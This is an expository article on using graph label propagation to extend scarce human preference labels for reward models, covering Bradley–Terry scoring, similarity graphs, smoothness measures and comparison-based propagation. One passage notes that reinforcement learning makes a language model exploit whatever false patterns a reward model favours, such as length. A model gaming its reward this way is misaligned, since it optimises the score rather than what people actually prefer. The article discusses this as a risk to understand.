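# Graph-based label propagation for human preference labels: when smoothness holds in reward modelling and when it fails

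## Preference labels, reward models and the smoothness assumption

Graph-based label propagation fills in missing labels in a collection where most items are unlabelled. A graph connects similar items, and each unlabelled item receives the weighted average of its neighbours' labels. In reward modelling, the items are responses written by a language model, and the labels are human judgements that one response is better than another. Developers use these labels to train assistants such as ChatGPT. The judgements are slow and expensive to collect, while a model can write more responses at almost no cost, so developers could have people judge a few responses and use the graph to label the rest. However, the graph records only which texts are similar, and people may judge two similar texts very differently.

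### From comparisons to scores

To produce a preference label, a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. For example, the prompt might be "When did people first land on the Moon?", with one response that gives the date in a sentence and another that buries it in three paragraphs about the Apollo programme. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers often discard the strength before training and keep only the winner.

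A preference label only ranks one response above another. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, and the winner merely less so. The label is also not ground truth in the way that the answer to a sum is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists factors that can influence it, including the instructions, the labeller's culture and the time available, and notes that a labeller may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. Two reasonable people may also disagree about which response is better.

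To turn comparisons into scores, most reward modelling relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 and called the scores "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each response i has a score f_i, and the chance that a person prefers i to j is

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f_i − f_j))).

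The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

The predicted probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to every score leaves that probability unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero lies. This is harmless within one prompt. But because people compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own zero. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes that a score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next. This is a problem for a graph that joins responses to different prompts, because it averages scores that may be measured from different zeros.

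The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a single ranking underlies the choices. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, and the model describes all 45 probabilities with nine free parameters. It cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A; Fang and colleagues give Rock–Paper–Scissors as the standard example. Users of the model mostly accept this limitation for the sake of a simple formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states explicitly that the model does not imply that human values are literally a single number, and Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

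### Training and using a reward model

Scores for ten particular responses are of little use by themselves, since a developer wants scores for responses that nobody has read. A reward model provides them. The usual construction, in Lambert's account, takes a language model and adds a small linear layer on top of its final hidden state, the internal vector it has computed by the end of the text. The layer outputs one number, the score f of that response to that prompt. For each labelled pair the model scores both responses, and training reduces the loss

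loss = −log σ(f_chosen − f_rejected),

where σ is the logistic function. If the chosen response leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the model's parameters is correspondingly larger. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, except that a neural network computes the scores.

Developers use the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps. They first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels on its responses and fit the reward model to those labels. Finally, the language model generates many new responses, the reward model scores them in place of the labeller, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model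 directly on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model but requires the same labels.

Errors in a reward model matter more than errors in an ordinary classifier because, as Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) stress in *reWordBench*, reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well. If the training data happen to favour long responses, the language model learns to write them. It would learn to exploit a false pattern from a graph in the same way.

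### Why labels are scarce and responses are not

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that commissioning human preference data costs about $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, based on an earlier dataset for which crowdworkers were paid at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Lambert puts the 2026 price at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars, per prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a very large preference dataset, reports $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each judgement taking between ten seconds and five minutes. These figures probably differ mainly because the tasks and workforces differ. The Skywork labelling was cheaper but still slow. Fewer than twenty trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the effort ran for about nine months.

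Banerjee and colleagues generated whole conversations with two candidate responses each and had a second AI model pick the winner, for a total of one to two cents per pair. At their prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones on the same kind of task. As one would expect from these prices, people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and an automatic procedure curated tens of millions more.

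Labels also go out of date. According to Lambert, preference data work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a team that trains a new model has reason to pay for new labels.

Label propagation has to compete with AI labels that cost one cent each. On helpfulness, Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic pairs did at least as well as models trained on human pairs at every budget where they tried both, up to $1,000. Human data overtook the synthetic peak only at $13,000, and only for two of the three base models. On summarization, human data never overtook it. An AI judge scored the comparisons, and the human check on that judge was limited to two of the paper's authors and 50 comparisons per task. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of what people favour. Still, a developer considering a graph has to compare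 it with getting labels from another model, as well as with having no extra labels.

### Embeddings, the similarity graph and learning from unlabelled items

Building a graph of similar responses requires a measure of similarity. This usually comes from an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) compares 24 such models, whose vectors contain between 384 and 4,096 numbers. Developers typically train embedding models on examples of similar and dissimilar texts, moving the vectors of similar texts closer together and the others further apart. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

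A similarity graph has one node per response, with edges from each response to its nearest neighbours and more weight on closer pairs. Building the graph needs no human input, so it can cover millions of unlabelled responses. For preference work, each node should hold the prompt together with the response, because the quality of a response depends on the prompt. For example, "20 July 1969" is a fine answer to "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?" but a useless answer to "Who commanded the mission?"

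Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled items together with many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled items carry no information about the right answer, but they show how the items are distributed. Suppose the responses fall into two well-separated clumps, and people have labelled one response in each. The labelled responses may be near the gap or far from it, so a learner with only those two labels has to guess where one kind of response ends and the other begins. The unlabelled responses make the gap visible. This helps only if the clumps correspond to the labels. If the clumps are topics, and good and bad responses occur in every topic, the learner can do worse with the unlabelled items than with the labels alone.

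Label propagation in its basic form is a transductive semi-supervised method, which means it labels only the items in a fixed pool. A new response has no node, so someone must extend the graph before it can receive a label. An inductive method learns a rule that applies to any new item. Reward models must be inductive because the language model keeps writing responses during reinforcement learning that did not exist when people did the labelling. A developer can combine the two approaches by propagating labels over a pool and then training a reward model on these pseudo-labels as if people had given them. A wrong pseudo-label can then cause errors on other responses, since the reward model may learn a rule from it. The transductive step is enough for ranking or cleaning an existing dataset.

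### The smoothness assumption

Label propagation assumes that labels or scores are smooth over the graph, meaning that responses joined by a strong edge have similar labels or scores. The way the graph is constructed does not guarantee this.

The smoothness assumption is plausible for paraphrases. A person who likes "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969" has little reason to dislike "The Apollo 11 Moon landing took place on 20 July 1969", so a label on one is good evidence about the other. Wu and colleagues treat this as a requirement on reward models: texts with the same meaning should get similar scores. Existing models often fail to meet it. When a language model reworded benchmark prompts and responses, a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy in picking the right winner fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the category. The researchers then trained another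 model with a penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. This reduced the loss from rewording from 5.0 points to 1.4 in ordinary chat, and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety prompts. The loss barely changed on difficult chat and reasoning prompts, and accuracy on the original, unreworded chat pairs fell by about three points. Smoothness across paraphrases therefore seems worth having, despite some loss of accuracy. However, the benchmark carried each pair's original winner over to the reworded version, so the experiment assumes, rather than tests, that people would judge paraphrases alike.

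Changing one digit gives the false sentence "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1959." Anyone who knows the date will strongly prefer the true sentence. But the false sentence differs from the true one by only that digit, while the paraphrase differs by several words. If the embedding reflects wording, the false sentence will be the nearer neighbour, and label propagation will pass the true sentence's good score to it.

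Fair evidence suggests that embeddings do behave this way with numbers. In tests by Opitz and Michail, two widely used models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". On average, the 24 models tested placed a quantity closer to the physically nearer of two others 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the similarities were strongly associated with how the expressions were spelled. Reweighting the vectors' dimensions helped only a little. For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that were identical except for a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake in reply to "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Across 13 embedding models, the correct answer lay closer to the question only 54% of the time. This test measures the distance from question to answer, not between the two answers,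 so it bears less directly on the Moon example. Both studies tested checkable correctness and collected no preferences, although few people would probably prefer the wrong number once they had noticed it.

The problem may extend well beyond digits. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) examined sentence pairs with matched word overlap and found that embeddings computed separately for each sentence were a poor guide to whether the two meant the same thing. The model did much better when it processed both sentences together. A similarity graph uses separate embeddings because processing every pair jointly would take far too much compute for a large pool. Rewording can also make embeddings less reliable. In *PTEB* (2025), a benchmark that paraphrases its test texts, the average scores of embedding models fell on 18 of 20 datasets.

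Placing a true and a false answer close together does more damage than placing paraphrases too far apart. Paraphrases that are too far apart have no edge between them, so the graph can't pass a label from one to the other. But when a true and a false answer are neighbours, the graph spreads a wrong label, and adding more unlabelled data of the same kind spreads it further.

Most pairs of responses differ in ways such as length, warmth of tone or whether they include a caveat, rather than being paraphrases or differing by one digit. An embedding may capture these differences, but it is not obvious in advance whether people care about them. The practical question is therefore when spreading labels over a graph adds correct information about what people prefer.

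## How labels spread over a similarity graph

The basic label propagation algorithm starts with one number for each labelled item, such as 1 for a response that people judged good and 0 for one they judged bad. A preference label compares two responses, so it needs a modified version of the algorithm.

Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced the algorithm in a 2002 technical report, *Learning from Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Label Propagation*. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, derived the same solution by looking for the smoothest labelling that agrees with the known labels. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, published a closely related method that lets the known labels change. Both later papers tested their methods on handwritten digits and newsgroup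 posts. The digit an image shows and the newsgroup a post came from are checkable facts, so these experiments provide no direct evidence about human preferences.

### Building the graph

Once an embedding model has processed the responses, each node gets edges to its k nearest neighbours, where k is a small number such as 10. Being a nearest neighbour is not always mutual, because a response in a sparse region may have its nearest neighbour in a dense cluster whose members all have closer neighbours. Zhu and colleagues joined two documents if either was among the other's ten nearest. This makes every edge run both ways but gives some nodes more than ten edges.

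Closer pairs get heavier edges. For newsgroup posts, Zhu and colleagues used the weight

w_ij = exp(−(1 − cos_ij) / 0.03),

where cos_ij is the cosine similarity of the two posts. A pair with similarity 0.99 gets a weight of 0.72, a pair at 0.97 gets 0.37, and a pair at 0.90 gets only 0.04. The constant 0.03 suited vectors built from word counts. Anyone using a modern embedding model would have to choose it again, since typical similarities differ from model to model.

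Keeping only the nearest neighbours makes sense because cosine similarity is much less informative when it is low than when it is high. Zhu (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, explains this with the same newsgroups. The first and last posts in a long discussion may share few words, but each post quotes the one before it, so a path of strong edges connects them. In Zhu's experiments, sparse graphs of this kind tended to perform better than graphs that joined every pair. Zhu attributes this to the many weak edges between different classes in a fully connected graph, which together form a strong connection.

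Two texts can be near neighbours because they share features unrelated to their labels. Zhu lists the five nearest neighbours of a post about computer monitors. Four are from the same discussion, and the fifth is about ordering a computer but contains the same author's signature. This link was harmless because both posts came from the same hardware newsgroup. In a preference dataset, a stock opening or a shared disclaimer could link a good response to a bad one in the same way.

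### Averaging until nothing changes

Let W be the matrix of edge weights, with w_ij = 0 where there is no edge. The degree d_i of node i is the sum of row i of W, and D is the diagonal matrix that holds the degrees. Write f_i for the current value of node i. The algorithm sets each labelled node to its label and each unlabelled node to any starting value, such as 0. It then replaces the value of every unlabelled node with the weighted average of its neighbours' values,

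f_i = (1/d_i) Σ_j w_ij f_j,

and repeats this until the values stop changing. The labelled nodes keep their labels throughout. The starting values of the other nodes have no effect on the final result.

In a simple example, four responses, A, B, C and D, are joined in a line by edges of weight 1. People judged A good and D bad, so f_A = 1 and f_D = 0. Nobody has judged B or C, which both start at 0. In the first round B moves to 0.5, halfway between A and C, while C stays at 0. In the second round C moves to 0.25, and in the third B moves to 0.625. The values settle at f_B = 2/3 and f_C = 1/3, where further averaging changes nothing because B is halfway between 1 and 1/3 and C is halfway between 2/3 and 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the algorithm labels B good and C bad.

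The cut-off needs care. When Zhu and colleagues tried to separate handwritten 1s from 2s using a fully connected graph of raw pixel distances, nearly all the values were close to 1, so the cut-off put most images in one class. The ranking of the values was still useful, and accuracy improved greatly once they rescaled the values to match the expected proportion of each digit. This is mildly encouraging for reward modelling, where the order of the responses matters more than any cut-off.

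### The energy and the exact solution

Averaging yields the smoothest possible values, in a precise sense. The Dirichlet energy of a set of values is

E(f) = Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²,

where the sum counts each edge once. It is zero when all connected nodes have the same value, and it grows when strong edges join very different values. In the chain, the solution 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 has three gaps of 1/3 and an energy of 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. The values 1, 1, 0, 0 have a single gap of 1 and an energy of 1. Squaring the gaps makes several small steps cheaper than one large one.

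At the minimum, the derivative of the energy with respect to the value f_i of each unlabelled node i is zero. This derivative is 2 Σ_j w_ij (f_i − f_j), so d_i f_i = Σ_j w_ij f_j, which is the averaging rule again. In terms of the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, the energy is fᵀLf, and it is minimised when Lf is zero at every unlabelled node. For B in the chain, the row of L is (−1, 2, −1, 0), so the condition is 2f_B = f_A + f_C.

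The same rule leads to a formula for the final values that needs no repetition. Define P = D^(−1)W, which divides each row of W by its sum. Let f_L hold the known labels and f_U the unknown values. P_UU is the part of P that links unlabelled nodes to each other, and P_UL is the part that links them to labelled nodes. Once the values have settled,

f_U = P_UU f_U + P_UL f_L.

Moving the first term to the left gives (I − P_UU) f_U = P_UL f_L, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

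f_U = (I − P_UU)^(−1) P_UL f_L.

The inverse of I − P_UU exists if every connected piece of the graph contains a labelled node. In the chain, P_UU has 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 off it, and P_UL f_L is (1/2, 0). The inverse has 4/3 on the diagonal and 2/3 off it, so the product is (2/3, 1/3), as before.

Methods for large graphs avoid computing the inverse directly. Repeated averaging works, but *Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian* (Calder and Drenska, 2024) recommends the preconditioned conjugate gradient method, a standard solver for linear equations that reaches the same answer much faster.

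### The random-walk reading

Each row of P sums to 1, so its entries can serve as the transition probabilities of a random walk. The walk starts at an unlabelled node, moves to a neighbour with probability proportional to the weight of the edge, and stops when it reaches a labelled node. The value f_i is the probability that a walk from node i stops at a node labelled 1.

This follows from the formula. The inverse (I − P_UU)^(−1) equals the infinite sum I + P_UU + P_UU² + …, so f_U is a sum with one term for each possible walk length. The term P_UL f_L is the chance of reaching a good label in exactly one step, P_UU P_UL f_L is the chance in exactly two, and so on. In the chain, a walker at B steps to A half the time and stops there. Otherwise the walker goes to C and returns from there to B half the time. The chance p of ending at A therefore satisfies p = 1/2 + p/4, which gives p = 2/3.

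If the labels are scores on a scale instead of 1s and 0s, f_i is an average of the known scores, each weighted by the chance that a walk from i ends at its node. Calder and Drenska expect good results when the clusters are well separated and the label rate is not too low, because a walk then usually reaches a labelled node before leaving the cluster.

Because propagated scores are averages, they can never lie above the highest known score or below the lowest, so the algorithm cannot identify an unlabelled response as better than everything people have judged. Adding a constant to every known score adds the same constant to every propagated one, so the choice of zero doesn't matter as long as all the scores on the graph share it.

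The weights in the average also depend only on the graph. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006) note in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* that, across this whole family of methods, the graph structure entirely determines how labels spread. If people give opposite labels to two close neighbours, the edge between them keeps its strength unless the developer also learns the edge weights from data. Zhu and colleagues themselves warn against fully trusting the graph, whose weights are "often poorly estimated in practice".

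### Allowing for wrong labels

Fixing the known labels makes sense only if they are right. A labeller may misread a response or click the wrong button, and the basic algorithm would spread that mistake at full strength. Bengio and colleagues describe a version that penalises departures from the known labels y_i instead of forbidding them. It minimises

Σ (f_i − y_i)² + μ fᵀLf,

where the first sum runs over the labelled nodes. The strength parameter μ sets the price of roughness relative to the price of contradicting a label. As μ approaches zero, the solution approaches that of the basic algorithm. As μ grows, the values flatten, and on a connected graph they all approach the mean of the known labels. The four-node chain with μ = 1 gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With a very large μ, all four values are close to 0.5.

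In this version, a labelled node's value is also an average, with its own label counted as one more neighbour of weight 1/μ. Suppose μ = 1 and a response labelled 0 has ten neighbours, all with edges of weight 1 and values close to 1. Its own label then counts for one eleventh of the average, and its value rises to about 0.91. If the label was a misclick, this corrects it. But if the response gives the wrong date for the Moon landing and its neighbours are ten correct responses with nearly identical wording, the same calculation erases a correct label. No value of μ can distinguish a labelling error from a real exception, because in both cases the node's label differs from its neighbours' values.

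Zhou and colleagues handle the trade-off slightly differently. In each round, every node takes a fraction α of its new value from its neighbours and the remaining 1 − α from its starting value. They also divide each edge weight by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. They set α to 0.99 in their experiments, so the neighbours dominated. Unlabelled nodes start at 0, so each round pulls them slightly towards 0. This does little damage in classification, where each class has its own column of values and only the largest counts, but it would matter for Bradley–Terry scores, whose zero is arbitrary.

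Avrachenkov, Chebotarev and Mishenin (2015), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Regularized Laplacian*, study a simpler formula with the same pull, f = (I + βL)^(−1) y, where y is 0 for unlabelled nodes. They show that β corresponds to the average duration of a random walk starting from the labelled nodes, so a larger β spreads each label further across the graph.

Zhu and colleagues soften a label by attaching an extra node to the item and putting the label there. For an unlabelled item, the extra node can hold an ordinary classifier's prediction instead. Zhu tested this on telling odd digits from even ones, giving the classifier's prediction a weight of 0.1 and the neighbours 0.9. The combination was more accurate than either the graph or the classifier alone. A developer could use an existing reward model's predictions in the same way, although success on digits is weak evidence that this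 would help with preferences.

### When the true labels are not smooth

Now suppose that A and C in the chain give the right year for the Moon landing and that B and D give the wrong one. The true labels are then 1, 0, 1, 0. The known labels at the two ends are the same as before, so the algorithm again returns 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. It therefore labels B good and C bad and gets both wrong, while random guessing would get one right on average.

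The algorithm correctly found the minimum energy, 1/3, but the true labels have an energy of 3, the highest that any assignment of 1s and 0s can have on this chain. The noisy-label version does no better, because B stays above 0.5 and C below it for every finite value of μ. More computing time would not help, so a developer would need a human label on B or C, or a different graph.

Zhu's digit experiments show a milder form of the same problem. When separating 1s from 2s, the better graphs beat a standard classifier trained on the labelled images alone, provided there were more than a handful of labels. Graphs built the same way from the same digit collection did not beat the classifier at separating odd digits from even ones. Whether labels are smooth depends on the question people are answering as well as on the graph.

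Label propagation also requires a stronger assumption than copying the label of the nearest labelled item. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the assumption that nearby items tend to share a label from the assumption that items in the same cluster do, even when they are far apart. Nearest-neighbour methods rely only on the first, while label propagation relies on both, and the chance that two nodes have different labels grows with the length of the path between them. If each edge had an independent 10% chance of joining nodes with different labels, and good and bad labels were equally common, two nodes five steps apart would share a label only 66% of the time.

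### Two measures of smoothness

A developer can measure smoothness by computing the Dirichlet energy of the human labels over the edges that join two labelled nodes. Propagated values are unsuitable for this because the algorithm sets them to keep the energy low. The energy also depends on the number of edges, their weights and the scale of the scores, so it is hard to interpret without a baseline. To get one, the developer keeps the graph and the set of labels fixed, randomly reassigns the labels among the labelled nodes many times, and computes the energy each time. If the human labels are smooth on the graph, their energy is clearly lower than that of the shuffled labels.

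For the chain, two 1s and two 0s have six possible arrangements, with energies of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and a mean of 2. The arrangement 1, 1, 0, 0 has an energy of 1, half the mean, and the alternating arrangement has an energy of 3, one and a half times the mean. Four nodes are too few to conclude anything, because a third of all shuffles have an energy of 1, the lowest possible.

Neighbour agreement is easier to explain to a non-specialist. It is the share of edges that join two nodes with the same label, which the literature on graphs calls edge homophily. It also needs a comparison with chance. If a share q of the nodes has the rarer label and the edges ignore the labels, both ends have the rarer label with probability q² and the commoner one with probability (1 − q)². The agreement expected by chance is therefore

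q² + (1 − q)².

This is 0.5 when the labels are evenly split and 0.625 when q is 0.25. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, give the example of a 98:2 split, for which random edges produce an agreement of 0.96. *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021) shows the effect in simulated random graphs of 100 nodes, with edges independent of the labels. Agreement rose steadily as the larger class grew. An unadjusted figure of 90% agreement may therefore mean only that most responses in the pool were good.

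The usual correction is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for a graph unrelated to the labels and 1 for perfect agreement. With q = 0.25, an observed agreement of 0.70 gives 0.075/0.375 = 0.2, or a fifth of the possible improvement over chance. With evenly split labels, the same 0.70 gives 0.4. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) also adjusts for nodes with many edges, which appear as neighbours more often. In effect, this changes q from the rarer label's share of all nodes to its share of all edge ends. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that in some graphs, removing an edge between different labels lowers this adjusted score when it should raise it. They propose a replacement that avoids this flaw in ordinary cases.

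When the labels are 1 or 0 and all edges have equal weight, the two measures contain the same information. The energy is then the number of edges that join different labels, and in a large graph the ratio of real to shuffled energy is close to one minus the corrected agreement. A corrected agreement of 0.2 therefore corresponds to an energy about 20% below that of shuffled labels. When the labels are scores, the measures no longer contain the same information, because agreement requires a cut-off between good and bad, while the energy also depends on how far apart two neighbours' scores are.

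## Spreading comparisons instead of scores

The averaging rule requires some nodes to have numerical values, but a preference label only compares two nodes. A developer therefore has to decide how each comparison should affect the value of each node.

Spreading comparisons involves two graphs. The similarity graph joins responses with close embeddings and needs no human input. An edge in it is a reason to expect similar scores. The comparison graph joins responses that people have compared, and each edge records which response won. Pairs joined in both graphs cause much of the difficulty, because their scores are expected to be similar even though one response beat the other.

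### Marking winners and losers

The simplest solution is to label every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, then run the algorithm unchanged. This assumes that a response that wins a comparison is good, regardless of what it was compared with.

Suppose a prompt has four responses whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. People compare A with B and C with D. A and C win and score 1, while B and D score 0. C ranks above B, although B is better, and propagation spreads C's score to every response that resembles it. Using the share of comparisons won helps only if the responses faced opponents of similar quality. An unlabelled response equally close to A and B gets a value near 0.5, which gives no information about its quality.

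*Criteria Sliders* (Tompkin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problem of unequal opponents by having the user rank all the labelled items together. The software converts the ranks into values between −1 and 1 and propagates those. The method also replaces the Laplacian penalty, which tends to push most continuous outputs close to zero in high-dimensional data. The experiments used images and three-dimensional shapes, with criteria such as the sleekness of 300 cars, so they tested judgements of an attribute, not preferences between texts. The ranking step is hard to copy in reward modelling, where a labeller usually sees two responses to one prompt and never ranks the whole collection.

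### Fitting hidden scores

A developer can instead treat the scores as unknown and look for scores that explain the comparisons while staying smooth on the similarity graph. This means minimising

−Σ log σ(f_i − f_j) + λ fᵀLf,

where the sum runs over the comparisons in which i beat j, L is the Laplacian of the similarity graph and λ sets the strength of the smoothness penalty. The first term is the usual reward-model loss, except that each response has its own free score and no neural network computes it. The second is the Dirichlet energy.

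The penalty lets comparisons affect the scores of responses that nobody has compared. If an uncompared response has A as its only neighbour, its best score equals A's, so its predicted probability of beating B is the same as A's. The method assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that neighbours have similar scores. When the two compared responses are themselves neighbours, the penalty shrinks the score difference that the label supports.

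To see by how much, suppose there are only two responses, joined by an edge of weight w, and one person has preferred A to B. Only the gap Δ = f_A − f_B matters, and the objective becomes −log σ(Δ) + λwΔ². Setting its derivative to zero gives

σ(−Δ) = 2λwΔ.

The left side is the fitted chance that B would win. It falls as Δ grows, while the right side rises, so there is exactly one solution. With λw = 0.1, Δ is about 1.18 and the fitted chance of the observed preference is about 76%. With λw = 1, Δ is about 0.22 and the chance is about 56%. The penalty shrinks the difference the person reported, even though there is no evidence that the person was wrong.

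Some shrinkage is unavoidable because the equation has no finite solution when λ = 0, as a larger gap always fits a single label better. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, restates the classical condition for finite, unique scores. For every split of the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that beat one in the other group. A dataset with one comparison per prompt cannot meet this condition. An ordinary penalty on large scores would also keep the gap finite, but it would ignore how close the two embeddings are. The graph penalty shrinks the gap most for the closest pairs, such as two sentences that give different years for the Moon landing.

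Removing the direct edge between A and B solves only part of the problem. Suppose the similarity graph still connects them through two other responses, with three edges of weight 1, and λ = 1. Dividing a gap of Δ into three equal steps minimises the smoothness penalty, which is then Δ²/3. The fitted chance that A wins is about 63%, compared with 56% for a direct edge, and additional paths would lower it. Responses to the same prompt are often close neighbours because they share a topic and often much of their wording. Embedding the prompt together with each response, which is otherwise sensible, probably brings them closer still.

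More labels on the same pair counteract the penalty. If ten people all prefer A and λw = 1, the condition becomes 10σ(−Δ) = 2Δ. This is the same equation as for one label with λw = 0.1, so the fitted chance is again 76%. The distortion is therefore worst when each pair has only one label, which is common when labels are expensive.

### Levels that no label determines

A developer could delete all similarity edges within a prompt and keep only those between prompts. But as Fang and colleagues note, a global ranking requires a connected comparison graph. When people compare responses only to the same prompt, the graph has at least one separate piece per prompt. With 1,000 prompts and two responses to each, there are 2,000 scores to fit and only 1,000 compared pairs. The labels therefore don't determine each prompt's overall score level.

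The similarity graph fixes these levels anyway, because the penalty is smallest when neighbours have equal scores. Suppose A beat B on one prompt and C beat D on another, with a fitted gap of 1 in each case. A single similarity edge between B and C makes their scores equal, which puts A two points above D. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then prefer A to D 88% of the time. Nobody has compared A with D, and the comparison may not make sense, since the two responses answer different prompts.

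*Semi-supervised Ranking Pursuit* (Tsivtsivadze and Heskes, 2013) ranks search results by comparing two documents only if the same query retrieved them. Its formula uses the Laplacian of the graph of these pairs to measure whether predicted score differences match known ones, not to make similar documents score alike. To learn from documents without scores, it trains several scoring functions on different descriptions of the same documents and penalises disagreement between their predicted score differences. This requires more than one informative description of each document, but it does not require scores to be smooth on a similarity graph.

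Edges between prompts can still carry useful information about gaps. In the two-prompt example, let g be the gap between A and B, and h the gap between C and D. If edges of weight 1 join A to C and B to D, the smallest possible energy is (g − h)²/2, because the fit can shift the second prompt's level freely. If nobody has compared C with D, the fit sets h equal to g and predicts that C would win, which is reasonable because C resembles A, the winner, and D resembles B, the loser. If the edges instead join A to D and B to C, the smallest energy is (g + h)²/2, and the fit predicts that D would win. A single edge gives no information about h, because shifting the second prompt's level can reduce the edge's energy to zero whatever g and h are.

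The fitted score gaps between responses to the same prompt therefore depend on both labels and similarity, but the difference in score level between two prompts depends only on similarity. A developer who uses one score cutoff to discard responses across all prompts would be relying on those levels.

### Comparisons as nodes

Since gaps are what people report, a developer can spread them directly by making each comparison a node. If e_A and e_B are the embeddings of two responses, the comparison has the description

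x_AB = e_A − e_B

and the label +1 if A won or −1 if B won. Edges join comparisons whose difference vectors are close. Every labelled node now has its own label, so the averaging rule applies without modification.

For example, suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, one for warmth and one for detail. A is (0.9, 0.2) and B is (0.8, 0.5), so their difference is (0.1, −0.3). On an unrelated prompt, C is (0.1, 0.6) and D is (0.0, 0.9), so their difference is the same. If people preferred B, the more detailed response, the graph predicts that they would also prefer D. Fitting hidden scores would count the closeness of A and B against the label, but this method does not. Subtraction also removes anything the two embeddings have in common, such as the topic, and the calculation does not use the prompts' levels.

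Swapping the two responses in a comparison must flip the sign of the prediction. A developer can ensure this by entering every comparison in both orders, with the reversed version represented by −x_AB and given the opposite label. Reversing all the vectors doesn't change the distances between them, so the graph stays the same while every known label changes sign. Because the averaging rule has only one solution, every propagated value must change sign too.

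Nearly identical responses remain difficult because their difference vector is close to zero. The comparison is therefore close to its own reversal, which has the opposite label, so propagation gives an unlabelled comparison there a value near zero. Cosine similarity avoids this because opposite vectors have a cosine of −1 however short they are, but it also gives a tiny difference, perhaps an accident of wording, as much influence as a large one.

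The method assumes that the same difference has the same effect everywhere. Extra detail may improve an answer about a medicine and spoil a reply to a greeting. Saha, Shivanna and Bhattacharyya (2018), in *How Many Pairwise Preferences Do We Need to Rank a Graph Consistently?*, study two measures of similarity between comparisons, and one of them is more cautious in this respect. Let K_ik be the similarity of items i and k, computed as the dot product of their vectors. Taking differences gives the comparisons (i, j) and (k, l) the similarity

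K_ik − K_il − K_jk + K_jl.

The stricter measure is the product K_ik K_jl, which is large only when i resembles k and j resembles l. A label about a greeting then has little influence on a medical question, provided their embeddings are far apart. However, the product does not change sign when one pair is swapped, so a developer would have to enforce the sign change separately.

A linear classifier trained on differences also guarantees a consistent ranking. Its prediction for a pair is the gap between two scores, so if it places A above B and B above C, it must place A above C. Such a classifier is a simple reward model, which a developer can train without a graph. Averaging over neighbouring comparisons doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. *Pref-Rank*, the algorithm of Saha and colleagues, predicts a winner for every pair, then sorts the items by their number of wins.

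### Preferences that fit no scores

Sometimes the labels themselves form a cycle, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. The reason is that, for any three scores,

(f_A − f_B) + (f_B − f_C) + (f_C − f_A) = 0.

A cycle of three preferences would require all three score gaps to be positive, which is impossible for any similarity graph because the gaps sum to zero.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced a method, known as HodgeRank, that measures how much of a set of comparisons scores can explain. Each edge of the comparison graph gets a number Y_ij for the average strength of preference for i over j, with Y_ji = −Y_ij. This could be the logarithm of the odds that people chose i. HodgeRank then finds the scores that minimise

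Σ w_ij (Y_ij − (f_i − f_j))²,

where w_ij is the number of times people compared i with j. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and whatever the scores leave unexplained is cyclic.

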